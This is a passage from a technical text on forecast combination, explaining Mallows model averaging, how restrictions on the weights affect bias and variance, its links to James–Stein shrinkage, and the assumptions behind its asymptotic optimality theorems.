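| Squares sum to one (unit norm) | larger than with no restriction | same upper limit as the simplex | needs a further condition | rarely |

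The variance limits describe the worst case, so the restriction with the lowest limit may not have the lowest variance in a given application. The ranking by bias also need not be strict, because restricting the search to the simplex adds no bias if the best weights already lie in it.

Without the sum-to-one restriction, a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased. For a series that fluctuates around 100, weights that sum to 0.9 make the combined forecast about 10 too low on average. Diebold pointed out in 1988 that this error is persistent if the series is. Unit-norm weights have a similar problem. Four equal weights with unit norm are 0.5 each, so the combination is twice the average forecast unless the forecaster rescales it.

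### Negative weights

Hansen wrote in 2008 that the Mallows criterion requires weights from the unit simplex. He cautioned that without the non-negativity restriction, the solutions can be "quite ill-behaved and have terrible empirical performance".

In the two-model formula without the floor at zero, an $F$ of 0.1 gives the larger model a weight of $1-1/F=-9$, so the combination multiplies the extra coefficients by $-9$. If the larger model adds one useless regressor with t-ratio $t$, then $F=t^2$, which is below 0.1 about a quarter of the time in large samples. The combination's coefficient on that regressor is $t-1/t$ standard errors. Since $1/t^2$ has an infinite mean when $t$ is normal, the expected squared error of the forecast is infinite too.

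Negative weights can also be sensible. In the earlier example of three nested models in which the two steps lowered the squared residuals by 3 and 8, the unrestricted Mallows weights are 0.67, $-0.42$ and 0.75. They multiply the coefficients from the first step by 0.33 and those from the second by 0.75, which is reasonable given how much each step improves the fit. Weights restricted to the simplex multiply both by 0.64, because with nested models they can never shrink an earlier regressor more than a later one. The restriction therefore does more harm when the regressors are in the wrong order.

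Non-negativity also works as shrinkage of a covariance matrix. Zou and colleagues take this result from Jagannathan and Ma, who proved it for financial portfolios in 2003. If $\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the forecasts, the weights that minimise $w'\Sigma w$ on the simplex also minimise $w'\tilde\Sigma w$ when the only restriction is that they sum to one. Here

$$\tilde\Sigma=\Sigma-\left(\rho\mathbf 1'+\mathbf 1\rho'\right),$$

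and $\rho(m)$ is the multiplier on the restriction $w(m)\ge0$, which is zero for every model with positive weight. The algebra holds for any such matrix, including that of the forecast errors. In the two-model example,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.1\\1.1&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.0\\1.0&1.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The restriction has the same effect as lowering the covariance from 1.1 to 1.0 and the second variance from 1.5 to 1.3. The restriction changes only the rows and columns of the covariance matrix for models that would otherwise get negative weight. These models tend to have the highest estimated covariances, and the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high by chance.

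If the true covariance is 1.1, restricting the weights to the simplex slightly increases the error variance, from 0.97 with the best unrestricted weights to 1. But the unrestricted weights are very sensitive to the estimated covariance. The weight on the second model is $-0.75$ if the estimate is 1.15 and $-0.13$ if it is 1.05, whereas the simplex weight is zero in both cases.

### Weights that need not sum to one

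Ando and Li (2017), in *A Weight-Relaxed Model Averaging Approach for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, keep each weight between 0 and 1 but drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. They first proposed this in 2014 for linear regressions with more regressors than observations, choosing the weights by leave-one-out prediction. This doesn't conflict with Hansen's warning, because their weights are never negative.

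They divide the regressors into groups and estimate one model per group. They want the sum of the weights to be free because each model captures a different part of the signal. Suppose there are five groups of uncorrelated regressors, each contributing a variance of 1 to the predictable part. Weights of one on every model recover the whole signal. Weights of one fifth, which sum to one, recover only a fifth of each part and leave a squared bias of $5\times0.8^2=3.2$. In a nested sequence, the largest model already contains all the regressors, so the sum-to-one restriction loses no signal.

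Zou and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They generated 10,000 observations with 42 regressors and a noise variance of 1, and averaged small models with or without shared regressors. The table gives the MSFE with Mallows weights in four of their sixteen settings.

| Regressors | Candidate models | No restriction | Sum to one | Each between 0 and 1 | Simplex | Unit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
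| Normal, uncorrelated | separate regressors | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 | 3.85 |
| Normal, correlated | separate regressors | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 1.76 |
| Heavy-tailed | separate regressors | 22.0 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | shared regressors | 484.3 | 397.0 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 25.7 |

Weights restricted to between 0 and 1, with no constraint on their sum, had the lowest MSFE, or tied for it, in 13 of the 16 settings. Weights that also had to sum to one beat unrestricted weights in only four settings, all with heavy-tailed regressors that the models shared. Requiring the weights to sum to one also set many of them to zero. In the first row, for example, 5 of the 11 models got no weight, compared with 1 of 11 without the constraint.

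These results are a poor guide to short samples, in which weights are much harder to estimate than with 10,000 observations. Each setting also appears to rest on a single simulated data set, because the share of zero weights always corresponds to a whole number of models. The heavy-tailed regressors have infinite variance, so another draw could give very different figures.

Zou and colleagues advise forecasters to choose the restriction by its purpose rather than by convention. They recommend unrestricted weights to get the best in-sample fit, weights that sum to one to get an unbiased combination, and non-negative weights to select only a few forecasts. They expect that adding restrictions will often lower the MSFE, but in their own simulations, weights restricted to the simplex (non-negative and summing to one) usually did worse than unrestricted weights.

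They also propose using the data to choose the restriction. The forecaster randomly splits the sample into three parts, estimates the models on the first, and estimates the weights under each restriction on the second. On the third, she measures how wide a prediction interval has to be to cover a given share of outcomes, and picks the restriction with the narrowest interval. With 120 quarterly observations, each part would have only 40, and a random split ignores the time order of the data.

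### Choosing the candidate models

If a model can include or omit each of 20 regressors, there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible models. The matrix $A$ would have 1.1 trillion entries and take up 8.8 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Feng and colleagues found that a standard quadratic programming routine ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine when there were more than 15 regressors.

They propose an algorithm that updates one weight at a time and never forms $A$. With 15 regressors it took about 100 seconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the standard routine, and the errors were almost identical. It stores one fitted value per observation and model, which takes about 4 gigabytes for 20 regressors and 500 observations. Each additional regressor doubles the storage, so 30 regressors would need more than 4 terabytes. With 20 regressors there are also about a million weights to choose,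 and choosing them from a few hundred observations leaves a lot of room for sampling error.

With 20 regressors, a nested sequence has only 21 models, including the empty one. But unless the regressors are lags, the forecaster has to choose one of $20!$ possible orders, about $2.4\times10^{18}$. Hansen called the nesting assumption "highly restrictive".

A forecaster can shorten the sequence of models by adding regressors in groups. Peng, Li and Yang (2023), in *On optimality of Mallows model averaging*, let the groups grow slowly with model size. With 200 observations and 40 regressors, one version of their rule gives models with 6, 13, 21, 31 and 40 coefficients. They also consider selecting one model first and averaging only models of similar size. The range of sizes is wide in short samples: with 200 observations, their example would include models from about a fifth to five times the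 selected size.

Screening removes regressors before averaging. Ando and Li regress the outcome on each regressor separately, then group the regressors by p-value. They discard the group with the highest p-values and form one model from each remaining group.

### Ordering the regressors with the same data

Sorting regressors by p-value uses the outcomes that later determine the weights. The Mallows penalty assumes $E[e'P(m)e]=\sigma^2k(m)$, which holds when the forecaster chooses the regressors of model $m$ without looking at $y$. If the forecaster uses the data to decide which regressors enter first, $P(m)$ depends on the errors, and the models fit more noise than the parameter count implies.

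Suppose 20 uncorrelated regressors are all useless, and $\sigma^2=1$. Adding a regressor picked in advance lowers the sum of squared residuals by 1 on average. Adding the one with the largest absolute t-ratio lowers it by about 4.9. Including that regressor therefore adds about 4.9 to the summed squared error of the fitted values, but the criterion's penalty is still $2s^2$, as for any single coefficient. The correct penalty would be about 9.8. MMA gives a useless regressor picked in advance zero weight in 68 per cent of samples, but it gives the one with the largest absolute t-ratio positive weight in almost all of them, typically close to 0.8.

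Leave-one-out errors don't solve the problem if the forecaster orders the regressors once on the whole sample, because each omitted observation has already influenced the order. She would have to reorder the regressors each time she leaves an observation out, and the leverage shortcut would then no longer work. K-fold averaging keeps the number of reorderings small.

Ordering the regressors from the data has limits, even when done carefully. Peng and colleagues suppose that the forecaster knows the sizes of all the coefficients, which shrink at a steady polynomial rate, but not which regressor each belongs to. They prove that, for any method, some arrangement of the coefficients makes the ratio of its risk to that of the best average of all subsets grow without bound as the sample size increases. However, the order need not be exact. If the forecaster can sort the regressors into slowly growing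 blocks by importance, the order within each block makes no difference in large samples, and nested averaging can match the best average of all subsets unless the coefficients shrink too fast. Economic theory or an earlier sample may provide this rough ranking without using the outcomes that determine the weights.

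## How sampling error in the criterion reaches the weights and the forecast

Even with the right penalty, the criterion is only an estimate, so the weights chosen by minimizing it contain sampling error. The effect on the combined forecast depends on how large the error in the weights is and how far apart the models' forecasts are. With two models, an error of 0.2 in the weight moves the combined forecast by a fifth of the gap between the two forecasts, so it does no harm if the forecasts are the same.

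### Two models that differ by four regressors

We can do an exact calculation for the two-model example if we assume that the larger model is correct and that the errors are independent and normal with known variance $\sigma^2=1$. The models share two regressors, and the larger one adds $q=4$ more. Let $\lambda$ be the squared signal that the smaller model misses, summed over the sample. Setting $\lambda=6$ gives the earlier example, except that the larger model now has no bias.

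With weight $v$ on the larger model, $n$ times the estimation risk, leaving out the shared regressors, is

$$\lambda(1-v)^2+4v^2=\frac{4\lambda}{\lambda+4}+(\lambda+4)\left(v-v^*\right)^2,\qquad v^*=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+4}.$$

The oracle weight $v^*$ is 0.6 at $\lambda=6$. An error of 0.1 in the weight adds 0.1 to the risk, and an error of 0.5 adds 2.5, which is more than the oracle risk of 2.4.

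The forecaster does not know $\lambda$ and observes only $D$, the fall in the sum of squared residuals when she adds the four regressors. The Mallows weight is $1-4/D$, or zero if $D$ is below 4. $D$ has a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of the sum of four squared independent normal variables with variance 1 whose squared means add up to $\lambda$. Its mean is $\lambda+4$ and its variance is $8+4\lambda$.

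At $\lambda=6$ the mean is 10, which gives the oracle weight exactly, and the standard deviation is 5.66. The weight on the large model is 0.08 at one standard deviation below the mean and 0.74 at one above. If the small model forecasts growth of 2 per cent and the large one 3 per cent, noise in the estimation sample can therefore move the combined forecast between 2.08 and 2.74 per cent within one standard deviation of the mean.

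The weight is also too low on average, because $1-4/D$ falls faster when $D$ is too low than it rises when $D$ is too high. Its mean is 0.48, and it equals zero in one sample out of eight.

### Errors in the fit, the noise variance and the penalty

Leaving out terms that do not depend on $v$, the criterion in this example is $(1-v)^2D+8v$. Its expectation is the true risk plus 4, so its sampling error is

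$$(1-v)^2\left(D-\lambda-4\right).$$

This error comes from the fit of the two models and is largest at the small model. At $\lambda=6$ its standard deviation is 5.66 at the small model, 1.41 at equal weights and zero at the large model. The true risk is 6 at the small model and 2.4 at the oracle weight, so the gap the criterion has to detect is 3.6, which is smaller than the typical error in measuring it.

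Minimising the criterion tends to select a weight at which this noise makes the criterion too low. At $\lambda=6$, the lowest value of the criterion corresponds on average to a risk of 1.77, below the oracle's 2.40, which is the lowest risk any weight can achieve. The combination with the estimated weight has a risk of 3.34.

Most of the 0.94 lost relative to the oracle comes from using the wrong weights. A forecaster who took a weight with the same distribution from an independent sample would still lose 0.83. The other 0.11 arises because the weight and the coefficients come from the same data. Noise that exaggerates the extra coefficients also raises $D$, so the larger model gets the most weight in the samples where its coefficients are most exaggerated.

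In practice the forecaster also has to estimate $\sigma^2$. With normal errors and 94 degrees of freedom, the standard error of $s^2$ is 15 per cent of the true variance. At $D=10$, an error of that size changes the weight from 0.60 to 0.54 or 0.66. Averaged over samples, estimating $\sigma^2$ adds only about 0.02 to the risk of 3.34. With 20 degrees of freedom, the standard error is 32 per cent and the added risk is about 0.07. Noise in $s^2$ is a minor problem unless the largest model has nearly as many parameters as there are observations.

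A penalty that is wrong for the data causes a different kind of error, which does not average out over samples. Suppose volatile periods coincide with extreme values of the extra regressors, so that each extra coefficient adds 2 to the risk instead of 1. At $\lambda=6$ the oracle weight is then $6/14=0.43$ and $D$ averages 14. The Mallows penalty still adds only 1 per coefficient, which gives a weight of $1-4/14=0.71$ when $D=14$. This mistake alone raises the risk from 3.43 to 4.57. Robust and leave-out criteria avoid it on average.

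Peng (2025), in *Mallows-type model averaging*, bounds the total effect of these errors for any set of least-squares models. The regressors are fixed and the errors independent, with equal variances and finite fourth moments, so the penalty is correct. The expected risk with Mallows weights exceeds the oracle's by at most

$$\frac Cn\left[\Big(\sum_m b(m)\Big)^{1/2}+\Big(\sum_m k(m)\Big)^{1/2}+E\left|\hat\sigma^2-\sigma^2\right|\max_m k(m)\right],$$

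where $C$ is a constant that Peng does not compute. The first two terms reflect noise in the fit, and the third reflects the error in the variance estimate. The bound holds in every sample size, unlike a limit theorem, but without $C$ it only shows how the loss grows.

In the worst case the bound is of order $(M/n)^{1/2}$. For a small number of models, Peng proves a second bound of order $M^2/n$, but it multiplies the oracle risk by a factor slightly above one. The second bound is tighter when $M$ is below roughly $n^{1/3}$, or 5 models for 125 observations. An earlier bound by Bellec, for normal errors and a known variance, is of order $(\log M/n)^{1/2}$. It barely grows with the number of models but, like the first bound, shrinks slowly as $n$ grows, even when there are only a few models.

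### The cost in estimation risk

The table gives the risk of each method in the example, again multiplied by $n$ and without the two shared regressors. "Mallows selection" picks the larger model if $D$ exceeds 8.

| Method | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=6$ | $\lambda=12$ | $\lambda=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 40 |
| Large model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 11.00 |
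| Oracle weights | 0 | 1.33 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.64 |
| Mallows averaging | 0.54 | 1.94 | 3.34 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Mallows selection | 0.95 | 3.22 | 5.22 | 5.02 | 4.00 |

Mallows averaging beats selection at every $\lambda$ except 40, where both almost always rely on the large model. At $\lambda=6$ and $\lambda=12$, selection does worse than using the large model. It often drops regressors worth having and keeps them mainly in samples that exaggerate their effect.

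Equal weights have a lower risk than Mallows averaging for $\lambda$ between about 1 and 11. In that range the oracle weight lies between 0.2 and 0.73, so a weight of one half is never far from it. Outside that range Mallows averaging has the lower risk, by a large margin when the signal is strong. At $\lambda=40$, equal weights have nearly three times the risk of Mallows weights. Mallows averaging also has a much milder worst case, since its risk never exceeds 4.

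All these differences shrink once the noise is added back. With $n=100$, the MSFE is approximately $1+(2+\text{risk})/100$, where the 2 is for the shared regressors. At $\lambda=6$ this gives 1.080 for the small model, 1.072 for selection, 1.060 for the large model, 1.053 for Mallows averaging, 1.045 for equal weights and 1.044 for the oracle. The best and worst differ by 3.4 per cent, and Mallows averaging and equal weights by 0.8 per cent. The difference between the squared errors of those two forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a forecaster would need roughly 1,300 independent forecasts for the gap to reach two standard errors.

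### Averaging as James–Stein shrinkage

In the two-model case, Mallows averaging multiplies the extra coefficients by $1-4/D$, or by zero if that is negative. This is the positive-part version of the James–Stein estimator mentioned earlier, with a penalty of 4 instead of 2.

The connection explains why estimated weights can work at all. Stein proved in 1956 that least squares is not the best way to estimate three or more coefficients together when the loss is the sum of squared errors. He also later found an unbiased estimate of the risk of shrinkage estimators, which accounts for the multiplier's dependence on the data. With $\sigma^2=1$ and a multiplier of $1-c/D$, it is

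$$q+\frac{c\left(c-2(q-2)\right)}{D}\quad\text{if } D>c,\qquad D-q\quad\text{if } D\le c .$$

With $c=q=4$ the fraction is zero, so the estimated risk is 4 whenever the large model gets any weight, the same as for the large model alone. The advantage over the large model comes entirely from samples in which $D$ is below 4 and the extra regressors drop out. These are 59 per cent of samples at $\lambda=0$, 37 per cent at $\lambda=2$ and 2 per cent at $\lambda=12$, which is why the advantage disappears as the signal grows. The minimum of the Mallows criterion is $4-16/D$ instead of 4 because the criterion doesn't account for choosing the weight from the same data.

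With more than two nested models, the risk splits into one such problem for each step of the sequence. Peng worked this out in a 2023 paper on shrinkage, *Model Averaging*, which happens to share its title with the lecture notes cited earlier. Let $\gamma(m)$ be the total weight on model $m$ and all larger ones. Step $m$ adds $q(m)$ regressors and a squared signal of $\lambda(m)$, and it contributes

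$$\lambda(m)\left(1-\gamma(m)\right)^2+\sigma^2q(m)\gamma(m)^2$$

to the risk. If the forecaster chose each $\gamma(m)$ freely between zero and one, minimising the Mallows criterion would give a separate positive-part Stein estimator for each step. MMA differs only in merging steps that come out in the wrong order.

Each step also adds its own estimation error. Suppose a forecaster has 16 extra regressors with a total squared signal of 24, spread evenly. If they enter as one step, the oracle multiplier is 0.6, and $D$ has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 11.3. When $D$ is one standard deviation below or above its mean, the weight is 0.44 or 0.69, and the risk is about 10.8, not far above the oracle's 9.6. If they enter as four steps of four regressors, the oracle risk is the same, but estimating the multipliers raises the actual risk to 13.3.

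If instead the first four regressors carry the whole signal, one step still has a risk of 10.8, while four separate steps reduce it to about 5.6. A finer sequence of models can therefore lower the risk when the ordering is good, but it makes the weights noisier under any ordering.

### When averaging beats the full regression

James–Stein shrinkage has lower risk than least squares for every value of the coefficients if the penalty is positive and at most $2(q-2)\sigma^2$, where $q$ is the number of extra regressors. The Mallows penalty is $q\sigma^2$, which meets this condition only when $q$ is at least 4. With one extra regressor and $\lambda=4$, for example, Mallows averaging has a risk of about 1.45, compared with 1 for the larger model.

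In 2014 Hansen extended the condition to any number of nested models. If each model adds at least four regressors to the one before it and the error variances are equal, the Mallows average has lower risk in large samples than least squares with all regressors, whatever the true coefficients are. The regressors do not have to be in the right order, but a good order makes the gain larger. The theorem covers stationary time series whose errors cannot be predicted from the past, and its risk measure corresponds to the one-step MSFE. The proof relies on nesting, and Hansen saw no obvious way to extend it to non-nested models.

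Unequal error variances make the requirement stricter. Let $r$ be the largest error variance divided by the smallest. With the ordinary Mallows penalty, $r$ must be below 2 and each step must add at least $4r/(2-r)$ regressors, which is 12 for $r=1.5$. With the heteroskedasticity-robust penalty, $r$ has no upper limit and each step must add at least $4r$ regressors, which is 6 for $r=1.5$. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so adding fewer regressors per step may still do well.

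Hansen tested the rule on simulated regressions with 12 regressors and 50 to 1,000 observations. Grouping the regressors in fours gave a lower error than the full regression in every setting, as did a Stein estimator that shrank all 12 coefficients together. Averaging all 13 nested models did worse than the full regression for some coefficient values. The grouped average also beat the ungrouped one in most settings, especially in large samples. When he reversed the order of the regressors, the grouped average put nearly all its weight on the smallest and largest models and did about as well as the Stein estimator.

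Despite the guarantee, in autoregressions with 12 lags the grouped average sometimes had a higher error than the full regression when the sample was short and the series strongly persistent. Hansen suspected that the large-sample approximations fail as a series comes close to having a stochastic trend.

The limit theorem describes what happens as the sample grows. For finite samples, *On the dominance of Mallows model averaging estimator over ordinary least squares* (Zhang, Ullah and Zhao, 2016) derives sufficient conditions for Mallows averaging to beat least squares. A companion working paper, *Grouped Model Averaging for Finite Sample Size* (Ullah and Zhang), derives such conditions for grouped averages and introduces a wider class of grouped estimators that can also beat least squares.

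The full regression is easy to beat, though, and a guarantee against it does not extend to other forecasts. In the two-model table, Mallows averaging beats the large model at every $\lambda$ but loses to equal weights in the middle columns.

### Liu and Kuo's plug-in criterion

The Mallows criterion starts from the residuals and corrects them. Liu and Kuo (2016), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, instead estimate the combination's squared bias and variance directly and add them.

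Liu and Kuo need a large-sample theory in which both squared bias and variance matter. If the coefficients stay fixed while the sample grows, the summed squared bias of a model that omits a useful regressor grows in proportion to $n$, but the variance part does not. The largest model is then always best in the limit, which doesn't help a forecaster with 100 observations. They therefore set the uncertain coefficients to $\delta/\sqrt n$ for a fixed vector $\delta$, so the coefficients shrink as the sample grows. In the example, this amounts to keeping $\lambda$ the same at every sample size.

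Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Rejoinder to the discussants*, defend this assumption, which they had used in earlier work on model averaging. Under it, "variances and squared modelling biases become exchangeable currencies", both of order $1/n$. They use it because it gives a good approximation at the sample size at hand, not because they believe that a parameter changes its value when the sample grows from 100 to 101.

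In this framework, $n$ times the estimation risk of a combination is approximately

$$w'\psi w,\qquad \psi(m,l)=a(m)'Qa(l)+\mathrm{tr}\left(QV(m,l)\right).$$

Here $a(m)$ is the bias that omitted regressors cause in model $m$'s coefficients, scaled by $\sqrt n$, and $Q$ is the mean of the products of the regressors. $V(m,l)$ is the scaled covariance matrix between the coefficient estimates of models $m$ and $l$. The diagonal of $\psi$ contains each model's squared bias and variance. The other elements show how much averaging two models helps, and they can be negative if the models' biases have opposite signs. $V(m,l)$ allows the errors to have unequal variances.

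The forecaster can estimate $Q$ and $V(m,l)$ accurately in a long sample, but not the biases. These depend on $\delta$, and the best available estimate of it is $\sqrt n$ times the coefficients in the full regression, whose sampling error does not vanish. The products of the estimated elements of $\delta$ also contain noise, which makes the squared biases too large on average. Liu and Kuo consider two ways to handle this:

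- Subtract the estimated covariance matrix of the noise, which gives an asymptotically unbiased criterion. With a common variance estimate, it leads to exactly the same weights as the Mallows criterion, and with White's robust covariance estimate, to the same weights as the heteroskedasticity-robust version.
- Leave the noise in, which overstates the bias of models that omit regressors and so shifts weight to larger models.

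In the two-model example, $\psi$ has $\lambda$ and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The unbiased variant estimates $\lambda$ by $D-4$, which gives the Mallows weight $1-4/D$ again. The biased variant estimates $\lambda$ by $D$, so the weight on the larger model is $D/(D+4)$. At $\lambda=6$, as $D$ goes from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, this weight rises from 0.52 to 0.80, while the Mallows weight rises from 0.08 to 0.74. The biased variant's weight is too high on average but varies much less. The table compares the risks of these weights and of the classic James–Stein multiplier.

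| Weight on the larger model (at least zero) | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=6$ | $\lambda=12$ | $\lambda=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, $1-4/D$ | 0.54 | 1.94 | 3.34 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| James–Stein, $1-2/D$ | 1.47 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.90 |
| Biased plug-in, $D/(D+4)$ | 1.31 | 2.08 | 2.95 | 3.50 | 3.93 |

The biased variant is worse than the Mallows weight when the extra regressors are nearly useless and better when they carry a moderate signal. Liu and Kuo found a similar pattern in simulations with 200 observations and all 32 subsets of five regressors, where the biased variant had the lowest risk over most of the range they tried. The unbiased variant did slightly better when the regressors explained little and were strongly persistent and the error variances were unequal. Liu and Kuo do not prove that the biased variant is better, and they leave its exact risk for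 future work. Their application to stock returns also favours the plug-in approach.

Liu and Kuo (2016) also tried fitting the weights to the regressor values from which the forecast starts, instead of to the average over the sample. This matches the forecaster's interest in a single forecast, but the criterion was unstable in their simulations because it depended so heavily on those few values. *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions* (Liu and Kuo, 2014), an earlier draft, defined the covariance matrix so that it also covered errors correlated over time, which the 2016 version rules out.

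### Whether the weights settle down

More data do not always make the estimated weights more precise. In the example, the effect of more data depends on how $\lambda$ changes with the sample size. If the four extra coefficients are fixed and not zero, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the sample. A value of 6 with 100 observations becomes 60 with 1,000, the mean of $D$ becomes 64, and the Mallows weight at that mean is 0.94. As the sample grows further, the weight converges to one. In a similar case, Hansen (2014) averaged six nested regressions for young children's test scores, fitted to 8,871 observations. The largest model got weights of 0.97 and 0.91 for tests at two ages, and the smallest got the rest.

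If the extra regressors are useless, $\lambda$ is zero and the weight has the same distribution at every sample size. The large model gets no weight in 59 per cent of samples and more than half the weight in 9 per cent. The combined forecast still converges, because both models converge to the same forecast, and the extra risk is $0.54/n$.

Qu and colleagues give the general condition for models with a fixed number of coefficients, estimated on stationary data. The condition is that exactly one weight vector on the simplex minimises the loss the combination would have if every model's best coefficients were known. Mallows and jackknife weights then both converge to that vector, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The vector may select a single model or a mixture. For example, two models with different, equally useful and uncorrelated predictors would each get a weight close to one half, and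 four times as much data would halve the typical error in the weights.

If several weight vectors minimise the loss, the estimated weights may stay random in the limit. The standard case is nested models whose extra regressors are useless, but this can happen with any set of models that can be combined in more than one way to produce the same best forecast. Qu and colleagues therefore give a second justification for their prediction intervals, which requires the combined fitted values to converge but not the weights.

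When the coefficients are of order $1/\sqrt n$, the weights stay random in the limit even though the models differ. For nested models, Hansen's theorem shows that both the weights and the set of models that get any weight still depend on the sampling error in the full regression. Liu (2014), in *Distribution Theory of the Least Squares Averaging Estimator*, shows that averages with fixed weights are asymptotically normal in this setting, while those with estimated weights have nonstandard limiting distributions. An ordinary confidence interval that treats the estimated weights as fixed can therefore be misleading.

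A heavier penalty stabilizes the weights when some regressors are useless. Suppose the penalty per coefficient is $\log n$ times the noise variance instead of twice the noise variance. With 100 observations, the weight on the larger model in the example becomes $1-9.2/D$, and the useless regressors get no weight in 94 per cent of samples. The risk at $\lambda=0$ falls from 0.54 to 0.04. But at $\lambda=6$ it rises from 3.34 to 4.58, which exceeds the risk of the large model alone, because the penalty also suppresses regressors that are worth including. The forecaster does not know which case she is in. *Cross-validation for selecting the penalty factor in least squares model averaging* (2022) proposes using the data to choose between the two penalties.

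## What the optimality theorems prove

Estimated weights can keep varying from sample to sample and still give a combination nearly as good as the best one available. This property is formally called asymptotic optimality, and it is the main justification given in most papers on Mallows and leave-out weights.

### The definition

For a given sample, let $\ell(w)=\lVert\mu-P(w)y\rVert^2$ be the loss of a combination. Its average over samples, for weights fixed in advance, is the summed risk $R(w)$, which is $n$ times the estimation risk. Let $\hat w$ minimise a criterion over a set $H$ of allowed weights. The method is asymptotically optimal if, as the sample grows,

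$$\frac{\ell(\hat w)}{\min_{w\in H}\ell(w)}\to1$$

in probability. A second version compares risks and requires $R(\hat w)/\min_{w\in H}R(w)\to1$. Some papers instead put the average loss with estimated weights in the numerator.

The denominator depends on the candidate models and on $H$, so a method can be asymptotically optimal even if all the candidate models are bad. The loss also measures error only at the regressor values in the sample. It matches the error of the next forecast only if the data are stationary and the models are small relative to the sample.

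The definition describes the ratio only in the limit and gives no sample size at which it gets close to one. In the two-model example with $\lambda=6$, counting the two shared regressors, the summed risk is 1.02 times the oracle's with equal weights and 1.21 times with Mallows weights. A theorem about the limit of the Mallows ratio does not help a forecaster choose between these weights in a sample of 100. Kabaila showed in 2002 that selection by AIC can be asymptotically optimal and still perform poorly in finite samples, and Peng notes that the same may happen with averaging.

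### Hansen's theorem

In 2007 Hansen proved optimality in the loss version for nested models, independent observations and errors with equal variances. The proof starts from the gap between the Mallows criterion and the loss. With known $\sigma^2$ this is

$$C(w)-\ell(w)=e'e+2e'(I-P(w))\mu-2\left(e'P(w)e-\sigma^2k(w)\right).$$

The term $e'e$ is the same for all weights. The other two terms have mean zero, and if the errors are normal, their sum has a standard deviation between $2\sigma\sqrt{R(w)}$ and $2.83\sigma\sqrt{R(w)}$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and a summed risk of 4.4, the standard deviation is 4.2 to 5.9, about as large as the risk the criterion estimates. It falls to 20 to 28 per cent of the risk when the summed risk is 100, and to 2 to 3 per cent when it is 10,000.

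The theorem requires the smallest summed risk to tend to infinity. This rules out any candidate of fixed size $k$ with zero bias, since its summed risk would stay at $\sigma^2k$ as $n$ grows. The estimation risk, $R(w)/n$, can still go to zero.

The criterion's error must be small at all weight vectors at once, because the minimisation searches over all of them. To ensure this, Hansen allowed only weights that are multiples of $1/N$ for some fixed $N$. At most $N$ models can then have positive weight, so at most $j^{N-1}$ combinations have model $j$ as their largest member. Combinations with large models have a high risk, which makes a misleadingly low criterion value unlikely. If the regression errors have finite moments up to order $4(N+1)$, the probability of such a value falls fast enough to offset the growing number of combinations.

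The theorem allows any number of models, as long as least squares can estimate the largest one. But its moment condition is severe. If the weights are restricted to a grid of tenths, the errors must have 44 finite moments, which excludes a $t$ distribution with 40 degrees of freedom, even though it looks almost normal. Hansen suspected that the grid and the moment condition were artefacts of the proof. He also noted that the optimality fails if error variances differ across observations. Jackknife averaging remains optimal in that case, although Hansen and Racine's proof also restricts the weights to a grid.

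### Continuous weights and other models

Wan and colleagues removed both the grid and the nesting. Their theorem allows any weights on the unit simplex and models with any linear combinations of the regressors. With only four finite moments, it requires

$$\frac{M\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(m)}{\left(\min_wR(w)\right)^2}\to0,$$

where $R(m)$ is the summed risk of model $m$ alone.

No single model has a lower risk than the best average, so the fraction is at least $M^2/\min_wR(w)$. With ten models and $\sigma^2=1$, the smallest summed risk has to be far above 100 for the condition to hold. One poor candidate can also break the condition, because a model that omits an important regressor has a summed risk proportional to $n$, and the smallest summed risk then has to grow faster than $\sqrt n$. The condition can therefore hold only if even the best average is fairly inaccurate.

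Later work weakened the condition. Zhang showed in 2021 that $M^2/\min_wR(w)\to0$ is sufficient on its own, so a few poor candidates do not rule out optimality. Peng proved optimality in risk under the original condition without the factor $M$, and also under Zhang's condition if the variance estimate is accurate enough.

### Dependent data

These theorems exclude autoregressions. In 2008 Hansen conjectured that optimality carries over to them, based on a model-selection result by Ing and Wei (2005). They proved that, for a stationary autoregression of infinite order with independent shocks, the lag length chosen by Akaike's or Mallows' criterion is asymptotically optimal. Optimality here is defined by the error of the forecast for period $n+1$, the error that matters to a forecaster. Extending the result from selection to averaging would require generalising three of their lemmas, which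 Hansen left to future research.

Zhang, Wan and Zou proved in 2013 that jackknife averaging with continuous weights is optimal for dependent data, and Xu and Zhang mention an extension by Zhao and others (2016) to weights that need not sum to one. The autocovariance-corrected Mallows criterion also has an optimality theorem, which compares the average with the best average of generalised least-squares fits, using a loss that allows for the correlation of the errors. All three results concern errors over the sample, so they do not prove Hansen's conjecture about the next observation.

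### How much the best average gains over the best model

Li proved in 1987 that selecting a model by Mallows' criterion is asymptotically as good as using the best single model. An optimality theorem for averaging therefore adds something only if the best average is clearly better than the best model. Peng and Yang determined in 2022 when this is the case for nested models with orthonormal regressors, and Xu and Zhang extended their result to grouped regressors and to errors that are correlated or have unequal variances.

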